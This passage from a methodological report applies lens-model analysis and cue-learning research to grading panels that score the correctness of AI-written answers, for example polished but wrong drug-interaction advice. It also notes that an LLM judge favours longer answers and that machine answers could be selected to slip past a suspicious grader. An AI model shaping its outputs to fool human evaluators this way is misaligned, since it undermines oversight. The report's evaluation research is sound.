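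This matters because a panel can address mismatch. The next table shows how well the same grader could do on the machine answers with different weights.

| How the grader uses the cues | Achievement |
|---|---|
| As now | .10 |
| Ignores length and terminology, otherwise scores as now | .26 |
| Uses only the checked claims, with a weight of .65 | .33 |
| Uses only the checked claims, with perfect consistency | .50 |
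| Uses the best weights for all three cues, with perfect consistency | .54 |

In the third row, the grader is less consistent than before (.65 against .755) but more than three times as accurate, because G has risen to .93. The only difference between the last two rows is that the best weights penalize length, which adds little.

But the same grader would do worse on human answers by relying only on the checked claims. Achievement would be .50 × .65, or .33, compared with .56 for the old weights. So one set of weights may not work for a panel that grades both kinds of answer.

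### Question difficulty and mixed sources

Models tend to write more on hard questions, so length can predict errors across a set of questions without helping a grader tell which of two answers to the same question is right. To remove differences between questions, the analyst can subtract each question's average from the cues, the scores and correctness before fitting the regressions, which requires several answers per question. In this version of the analysis, questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to the estimated validities, so the useful sample may be much smaller than the total number of answers.

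Both versions are valid. The analysis across questions suits graders who see one answer per question, and the analysis within questions suits graders who choose between several answers to the same question.

Pooling sources can hide the shift the panel wants to measure. Suppose length has a validity of .40 in the human answers and −.20 in the machine answers, as in the example. Suppose also that the machine answers are on average 1.5 standard deviations longer and 0.8 standard deviations more correct. A single analysis of equal numbers from each source would then give a validity of .30. An analyst would conclude that length was still a good cue, although it is misleading among the machine answers. The same can happen when a panel pools answers from several models that differ in both length and accuracy, so each model needs its own analysis.

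### Narrow ranges and right-or-wrong keys

A restricted range can distort the grader's estimated weights as well as the validities. Suppose a grader gives two extra points for every hundred words, and the standard deviation of length is 200 words among the human answers and 60 among the machine answers. A one-standard-deviation difference in length then changes the score by 4 points in the human set and 1.2 in the machine set. The standardized weight will probably fall, and the grader will seem to have stopped relying on length although the rule is the same. The analyst should therefore report points per hundred words and the spread of each cue alongside the standardized figures.

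A right-or-wrong key can also distort the comparison, because a cue's correlation with the key depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose correctness is a matter of degree and normally distributed, a cue correlates with it at .40, and the key records only whether an answer clears a threshold. If half the answers clear it, the cue's correlation with the key is .32. If 90 percent do, it is .23. So if people get half the questions right and the model gets 90 percent right, every cue will seem to lose more than a quarter of its validity, even though its relation to the underlying quality is the same in both sets.

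This problem distorts R_e and achievement but has little effect on G, because G depends only on the relative sizes of the validities, which all shrink in the same proportion. A panel can reduce the distortion by choosing questions that people and the model get right about equally often, or by replacing the key with a finer measure, such as the number of serious errors.

### How many answers the panel needs

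A panel needs about 194 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20 at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 80 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval around an estimated validity of −.20 for length would run from −.40 to .02, so the panel couldn't be sure that length was related to correctness.

Smaller changes take more answers to detect. About 43 answers from each source would be enough to detect a change in correlation from .40 to −.20, but a fall from .40 to .20 would take about 325 from each. These figures assume independent answers. Four answers to the same question provide less information than four answers to different questions, so the analyst should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

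A grader may still use a cue whose weight is not statistically significant, because significance also depends on the number of judgments. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reexamines several studies, including one in which seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. When they judged 128 written descriptions with eleven cues, an average of 10.1 cues had significant weights, compared with 0.9 when they judged eight photographs twice each. This difference came largely from having 16 judgments instead of 128. The original researchers inferred that the judges had used less information with the photographs, but many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions.

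Beckstead cites earlier recommendations of at least 50 cases per judge, and preferably 80 or 90, for a study with four to ten uncorrelated cues. Correlated cues require more cases. If length and terminology correlate at .60, a panel needs about 56 percent more answers to estimate the weight of either cue as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated.

Judges in such studies usually manage 40 to 75 cases an hour, but two-page answers take longer. At ten minutes each, 194 answers would take a grader more than 32 hours. Each grader can instead score a random sample of about 80, which is enough to estimate the weights that best reproduce that grader's scores. The only other inputs to G are the weights that best predict correctness, which the panel can estimate from all the answers, and the correlations among the cues.

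A long list of cues can also inflate R_e, because regression fits noise. If k cues are unrelated to correctness, their squared multiple correlation with it across n answers averages k/(n − 1). For 20 such cues and 80 answers, this is .25, which corresponds to an R_e of about .50. With three such cues, R_e would be about .19.

The remedy is cross-validation. The analyst sets aside part of the answers, fits the regression to the rest, and tests how well it predicts the part set aside, repeating this until every answer has been set aside once. All the answers to one question should go into the same part, because otherwise the regression can predict well just by capturing which questions are easy. Beckstead also regards predicting new cases as the real test of a model of someone's judgment.

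### Changing a cue to see whether scores follow

When cues overlap, a regression may not show which one a grader uses. For example, long answers might get high scores because they are long or because they contain more technical terms. An experiment can separate the two effects.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with judges that have to find the step at which something went wrong. It moves a cue while leaving the error where it is, for example by changing which step is the last to contain any reasoning. It then measures how often the judge's answer moves with the cue, counting only cases in which the judge had originally named the step the cue pointed to. A judge can also depend on a cue without following it, in which case its accuracy drops when the cue moves. For cues in the wording, the paper paraphrases the relevant text and, as a control, a different step.

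A panel could adapt this by preparing a short and a long version of each of forty answers. The long version would add restatements but keep the same claims and errors. For each answer, half the graders would see the short version and half the long one. If the long versions score higher for correctness, the graders are rewarding length itself. As a control, the panel could reword some answers without changing their length.

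The effect of removing a cue altogether is harder to interpret, because graders may turn to a related one. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that when one personal attribute was hidden from language models standing in for survey respondents, their answers seemed to rely on another instead. A panel that removes headings and sees no change in scores should therefore check whether graders now rely more on another cue, such as length.

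### Two published analyses and what they leave open

Laubrock carried out most of this procedure, but with language models as the judges and authorship as the criterion. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They classified 300 short German chat messages, 61 from students and 239 from AI systems, as written by a person or an AI. A computer program measured 34 cues, including sentence length, word frequency and features the students associated with AI text.

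The cues predicted authorship with an R_e of .56 in the sample but only .40 after cross-validation. A gap like this is expected, because by the formula above, even 34 useless cues would produce an R_e of about .34 in a sample of 300 messages. Laubrock kept each student message in the same part of the data as the AI messages derived from it, so their shared topic could not improve the regression's predictions.

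Four of the models had a cross-validated G between −.49 and −.61 after post-training. Three of the four (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus) treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, although in this set the students used more of both. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated view of AI writing as formal and elaborate, which doesn't fit current models imitating a group chat. This explanation can't be tested directly with these data. The mismatch was not universal, since one other model weighted the cues in the opposite direction and had a G of .37.

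Laubrock also analyzed 1,600 hotel reviews, half from guests and half from people paid to invent a stay. People wrote all of them, so the criterion was whether a review was genuine. With only 15 cues and many more texts, R_e was .56 in the sample and .55 after cross-validation. Every post-trained model in the analysis treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue's validity was only .03. These models ignored first-person pronouns, the cue most strongly correlated with whether a review was genuine (−.33).

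For one of these models, Gemma 3 4B, G fell from .83 to .26 with post-training. The reviews contained enough information for much higher achievement, but even if the model had applied its weights with perfect consistency, it could have reached at most .26 × .56, or about .15, apart from any contribution from C.

The closest work on human judges is De Los Santos's (2026) George Mason University dissertation, *Mapping Cues of Perceived Humanness*. In its three studies, people tried to distinguish human-written paragraphs from machine-written ones in several genres. Two of the studies used the lens model to estimate cue validity, cue utilization and achievement, and the last also tracked eye movements to compare successful judges with unsuccessful ones. A grading panel could use eye tracking to see whether graders read the passage that contains an error. But these studies again judged accuracy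 by authorship, so their cue validities don't apply to correctness.

No published lens model study appears to have used the correctness of AI-written answers as its criterion. In the closest study, *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2021), people read transcripts of testimony and judged whether each statement was accurate. Earlier research had found that incorrect statements contain more signs of effortful recall, such as hesitation. Readers did better than chance and relied on these signs to some extent, and police detectives did no better than laypeople.

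Relying only on the effort cues would have worked at least as well as the readers' own judgment, and in the best case much better. The readers may have given these cues too little weight, added misleading ones, or used the right weights inconsistently. Fitting the two regressions would help tell these explanations apart, since the first two would lower G and the third would lower R_s.

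## Can graders be retrained to discount a cue?

In the three-cue example, the grader's achievement on machine answers would rise from .10 to .26 if the grader stopped giving credit for length and terminology. Asking graders to do this may not be enough, because in laboratory experiments people kept using irrelevant cues after hundreds of trials and adjusted slowly when a cue lost its validity. The same research suggests which kinds of training help.

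### Three kinds of feedback

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on how people learn to use uncertain cues. In one early experiment (Todd and Hammond, 1965), 72 students estimated the number on the back of each card from the size of a circle on the front and the positions of a line across the circle and a pointer on its edge.

Researchers can help people learn such a task in several ways. Outcome feedback gives the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback shows judges their own weights. Task-information feedback tells them how each cue is actually related to the criterion. A pharmacist might hear, respectively, "that answer was wrong", "you gave two extra points for every hundred words", or "length was unrelated to correctness in these answers". (Some papers use "cognitive feedback" for a combination of the judge's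 weights and the true validities.)

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in experiments that allowed people to learn. Over an average of 103 trials, achievement rose by .18 from a starting level of .41. The table breaks the gain down by type of feedback. G·R_s, the product of matching and consistency, measures how well people use the cues regardless of how predictable the task is.

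| Feedback | Environments | Starting achievement | Gain in achievement | Gain in G·R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | .33 | .26 | .28 |
| Outcome | 99 | .44 | .15 | .17 |
| Cognitive | 25 | .34 | .21 | .25 |
| Task information | 33 | .23 | .29 | .35 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because the groups that started lowest had the most room to improve. After controlling for starting level and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about .08 to .12 to the gain in G·R_s, while outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect. They conclude that task information is the most effective kind of feedback, but in the same analysis it had no significant effect on the gain in achievement. In some regressions, people with more initial expertise learned less, which is discouraging for panels of experts.

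### Why right answers can get in the way

Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973), whose experiment Holzworth summarizes, gave 30 undergraduates the right answer after every trial (outcome feedback), information about the task, or both. Students could improve without outcome feedback, and it made their performance worse. In two experiments with 160 undergraduates, Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) found that outcome feedback made people less consistent, which is a likely reason for the worse performance. Task information improved their matching.

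When cues are uncertain, even the best weights often lead to a wrong judgment, so a grader who reacts to every mistake will keep changing weights that were fine. In the three-cue example, the best weights give an achievement of .54 on machine answers. If scores and correctness are both normally distributed, a grader using these weights would pick the better of two answers only 68 percent of the time, and each mistake would look like evidence that the weights were wrong.

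Graders can learn more from an outcome than the students could from a number on a card. A pharmacist who learns that an answer was wrong because it misused "clearance" knows what to check next time. Graders should therefore hear why an answer was wrong and how often answers of that kind are wrong.

Several experiments support telling people how well each cue predicts the outcome. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) had 12 undergraduates judge the achievement of 30 others from five test results. Their judgments were much more accurate when they knew how well each test predicted achievement, and also showing them how much weight they gave each test didn't help further. In Newton's (1965) study of school grades, predictions improved in all three conditions that included information about how well the cues predicted grades.

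In the largest experiment on feedback, Castellan (1974) gave 972 undergraduates periodic messages about their percentage of correct responses, the cues' validities, their own weights, or both validities and weights. None of the messages improved performance, and all but the percentage correct made it worse. Some groups saw figures based on only the last 20 trials. A correlation from 20 cases has a standard error of about .2, so those figures were partly noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because other groups saw figures based on all previous trials. Still, a panel should give graders validities from a large set of answers and avoid updating them after every batch.

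### Numbers that contradict what people believe

An experienced grader may find it hard to accept that longer answers are no more likely to be right. Miller (1971), in another experiment from Holzworth's collection, tested this kind of conflict with 444 clinicians, statisticians and first-year students. The participants predicted students' exam results from three cues, knowing each cue's correlation with the results. One cue, an essay mark, correlated at −.32, so students with better essays tended to do worse in the exam.

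In most conditions the cues had false labels or none, so Miller could vary whether a label made its correlation seem plausible. Everyone except the statisticians did worse when the labels clashed with the correlations, even though they had been told the correct figures. Adelman (1977) found that when the subject matter suggested the wrong relations, information about the true relations worked no better than outcome feedback. The information did help when the researcher took steps to keep participants highly motivated.

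A panel should therefore give the reason a cue has lost its validity as well as the figure showing that it has. A note such as "The model writes these headings whether or not it describes the interaction correctly" gives a grader a reason to believe the figure.

### How fast people adjust

Castellan (1973), in *Multiple-cue probability learning with irrelevant cues*, studied how well people ignore useless cues. The 595 participants predicted which of two events would occur from one useful cue and different numbers of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant cues lowered performance, and this effect had shrunk but not disappeared after 400 trials. The effect was greatest when the useful cue was moderately valid, as most content cues in grading probably are.

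Other experiments changed the validities partway through. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) had 29 nurses make 200 predictions from three cues and showed them the right answer after each one. The correct weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the first 100 trials, and 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for the second 100. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the change they didn't rank them correctly until the third block of 20. A correct ranking doesn't mean that they had stopped using the cue that no longer worked.

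Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha (1973) lowered the validity of a single cue from .895 to .634 for some of their 180 participants. Those participants kept relying on the cue more than its new validity justified. How much participants were told about the change had no systematic effect.

People may get better at adjusting with experience. Castellan and Swaine (1977) changed the cues' validities on each of five successive days, and their 27 participants adapted faster as the days went on. This matters for panels that have to relearn the cues whenever they grade a new model.

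The 41 to 60 trials that the nurses needed would take a grader 7 to 10 hours at ten minutes per answer. Graders could take longer because they have far more practice with the old weights than the nurses had. But they would also be told how valid each cue is, which the nurses were not.

### Practice pairs

A training session could start by giving each grader a page that shows how much weight they put on each cue, beside the cue's measured validity in human and machine answers. The grader would then practice on examples in which polish doesn't predict correctness. The simvastatin question can supply all four combinations of polished or unpolished and correct or incorrect answers.

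| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | Headings, the enzyme, and advice to stop simvastatin during the clarithromycin course | The same headings and enzyme, and advice to take the drugs twelve hours apart |
| Plain | "Stop the statin until the antibiotic course is finished." | "Take both, but twelve hours apart." |

A practice set needs polished correct answers and plain wrong ones. If it contained only polished wrong answers and plain correct ones, polish would correlate with correctness at −1, and a grader could judge every answer correctly by whether it was plain. In a set of 40 with 15 polished wrong, 15 plain correct, 5 polished correct, and 5 plain wrong answers, the correlation would still be −.50. With ten of each kind it is zero, so graders learn to ignore polish.

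When length has a slightly negative validity, as in the three-cue example, teaching graders to ignore it is simpler than teaching them to penalize it and achieves nearly as much. People find negative relations difficult to learn. In Schmitt and Dudycha's (1975) experiments, which Holzworth includes, 80 undergraduates failed to learn tasks in which the cues had negative validities.

Half the answers in a balanced practice set are wrong. If only a tenth of the AI-written answers in ordinary work are wrong, graders trained on that set may become too suspicious and fail correct answers. The panel should tell graders the real proportion of wrong answers and compare how many right and wrong answers they pass before and after training.

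To test whether the training worked, the panel can have graders score new answers without feedback and then re-estimate the weight they give each cue. A comparison group should practice on the same answers without seeing any validities. People in Karelaia and Hogarth's data improved even without feedback, so without this group the panel could mistake gains from practice for effects of the training.

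The evidence for this kind of training comes from laboratory tasks and may not transfer fully to AI answers. Most participants were students who were given a few cues, while graders have to find the cues in pages of prose. Karelaia and Hogarth report that achievement rose by an average of .38 in the 13 environments where people had to find the cues themselves, compared with .16 in the others. That is encouraging, but the people who had to find the cues also started lower, at .22 compared with .43.

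Discussion among graders could also undo some of the training. In one of Brehmer's (1973) experiments, people who relied only on a valid cue began to use an invalid one after working with a partner who used it. Andersson and Brehmer (1977) saw a similar change in people learning alone, so the partner may not have been the cause. Panels that meet to reconcile scores could still check afterwards whether graders have changed how much weight they give each cue.

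### When graders overcorrect

A grader who has learned that polish is misleading may start to penalize it. The next table uses the three-cue example again, in which length and terminology each have a validity of .40 in human answers. In machine answers, the validity of length is −.20 and that of terminology is .00. The grader uses the checked claims in the same way throughout.

| Treatment of length and terminology | Achievement on human answers | Achievement on machine answers |
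|---|---|---|
| Rewards them as before | .56 | .10 |
| Ignores them | .26 | .26 |
| Penalizes them as heavily as before it rewarded them | −.16 | .30 |

For machine answers, penalizing both cues works slightly better than ignoring them, but only because length has negative validity there. If its validity were zero, achievement would fall to .20, which is worse than ignoring both cues. For human answers, the penalty would make the grader tend to prefer wrong answers to right ones.

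The risk is greater if the instruction is a vague warning about "AI style", because people have mistaken ideas of it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman report six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether online profiles were written by a person or a model. In the three main experiments, they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Neither telling people after each judgment whether they were right (51.2 percent, compared with 50.3 without feedback) nor paying them for accuracy made much difference.

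The researchers fitted one regression to readers' guesses and another to the true source, as in a lens model. The table shows odds ratios for some of the features. A ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with higher odds of a guess of "AI" in the first regression, or of actual AI authorship in the second.

| Feature of the profile | Readers guessed AI | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
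| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |

Readers were right about repetition and nonsense, although they gave repetition too little weight. They were wrong about the other four features. A grader who shared their beliefs and tried to penalize machine style would take points off for grammatical mistakes and unusual phrases, which were both more common in the human profiles.

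Jakesch and colleagues also selected AI-written profiles that a program predicted would seem human. Readers judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written. Someone could select machine answers the same way to get them past a suspicious grader.

The AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the table is a poor guide to current models. Newer models tend to choose longer words when they polish scientific abstracts, so the readers' belief about long words may now be correct for some kinds of text. The study is also about authorship, not correctness. An instruction to graders should therefore specify the cue and how to treat it, as in "Don't add or subtract correctness points for the number of headings."

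### One set of weights or two?

Graders who know the source of each answer could in principle weight a cue differently in human and machine work. Two studies in Holzworth's bibliography suggest that people can do this, but imperfectly. Azuma and Cronbach (1966) found that people learning a rule with several cues divided the material into groups and found a separate rule for each. In an experiment by Brehmer (1973), 96 students learned two single-cue tasks at the same time. Their responses to the two tasks differed, but less than when people learned the tasks separately.

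In Brehmer's experiment, a cue with low validity disrupted learning of a cue with high validity more than the reverse. If the same happens in grading, learning that terminology is useless in machine answers could make graders give it too little credit in human ones. Grading the two sources in separate batches, or with separate graders, might reduce this effect.

When the source is hidden, a grader must either use one set of weights for every answer or guess who wrote each one. Suppose each source supplies half of the answers in the three-cue example, and the two halves have the same averages and spreads on every measure. The grader's consistency is still .755, except in the third row, where ignoring the two cues lowers it.

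| Weights | Achievement across all answers |
|---|---|
| Best weights for each source, with the source known | .49 |
| Best single set of weights | .41 |
| Old weights, ignoring length and terminology | .26 |
| Old weights | .33 |

Telling graders to ignore length and terminology would make this panel less accurate if they changed nothing else, because these cues still indicate correctness for half of the answers. The best single set of weights puts some weight on length and terminology but most on the checked claims.

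Guessing the source helps only graders who guess accurately. If guesses are unrelated to the cues, a grader who uses the best weights for the guessed source must guess correctly about 74 percent of the time to match the achievement of .41 from a single set of weights. Readers of online profiles guessed correctly 52 percent of the time, and at that rate achievement would be .35. Experienced graders may recognize current models' answers more often, but a panel should test this before relying on it.

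### Alternatives to retraining

A panel can also change the answers, the scoring form or the final scores. These changes avoid asking graders to ignore a cue they can see, but they don't teach graders to rely more on better cues, such as the checked claims.

Removing bold text, headings and bullet points is easy and prevents graders from rewarding them. But some formatting carries meaning. A dosing schedule that is clear as a table may be ambiguous as a line of text, so a grader may misread a correct answer. Removing formatting also doesn't change an answer's length or terminology, so graders can still reward those.

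The panel can equalize length by asking every writer for about 300 words, but this changes what they write. A writer who has to cover fifteen possible drug interactions may leave one out to stay within the limit. Cutting long answers afterwards is worse, since the cut may remove the recommendation or an important exception. If another model shortens the answers, it can introduce an error or remove one, and graders then score a text that nobody will use.

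Separate scores for correctness and presentation let graders reward a clear answer under presentation and let the analyst look at the correctness scores alone. But a tidy answer may still receive a higher correctness score than an untidy one with the same content. Having graders commit to a correctness score first may help, and the panel can check by giving them tidy and untidy versions of the same answers. If the panel adds the two scores, a well-presented wrong answer can still outscore a badly presented right one.

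An analyst can adjust scores statistically. If a grader gives b extra points per word, the analyst subtracts b times the difference between an answer's length and the average length. But longer answers may score higher because they are better. Suppose half the answers are complete and average 450 words, while the other half are incomplete and average 250, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each half. The grader gives complete answers ten extra points and doesn't reward length. A regression on length alone would still give an estimate of 2.5 extra points per hundred words, and subtracting them would shrink the advantage of complete answers from ten points to five.

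AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, adopted a correction of this kind in 2024. A language model compared each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, and it tended to favor longer ones. The benchmark's developers fitted a regression that included the difference in length, then estimated how often each chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. They judged the correction partly by whether it brought the rankings closer to those from people's votes, which measure preference rather than correctness. The correction was also designed to rank chatbots over many answers, whereas a hospital panel has to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.
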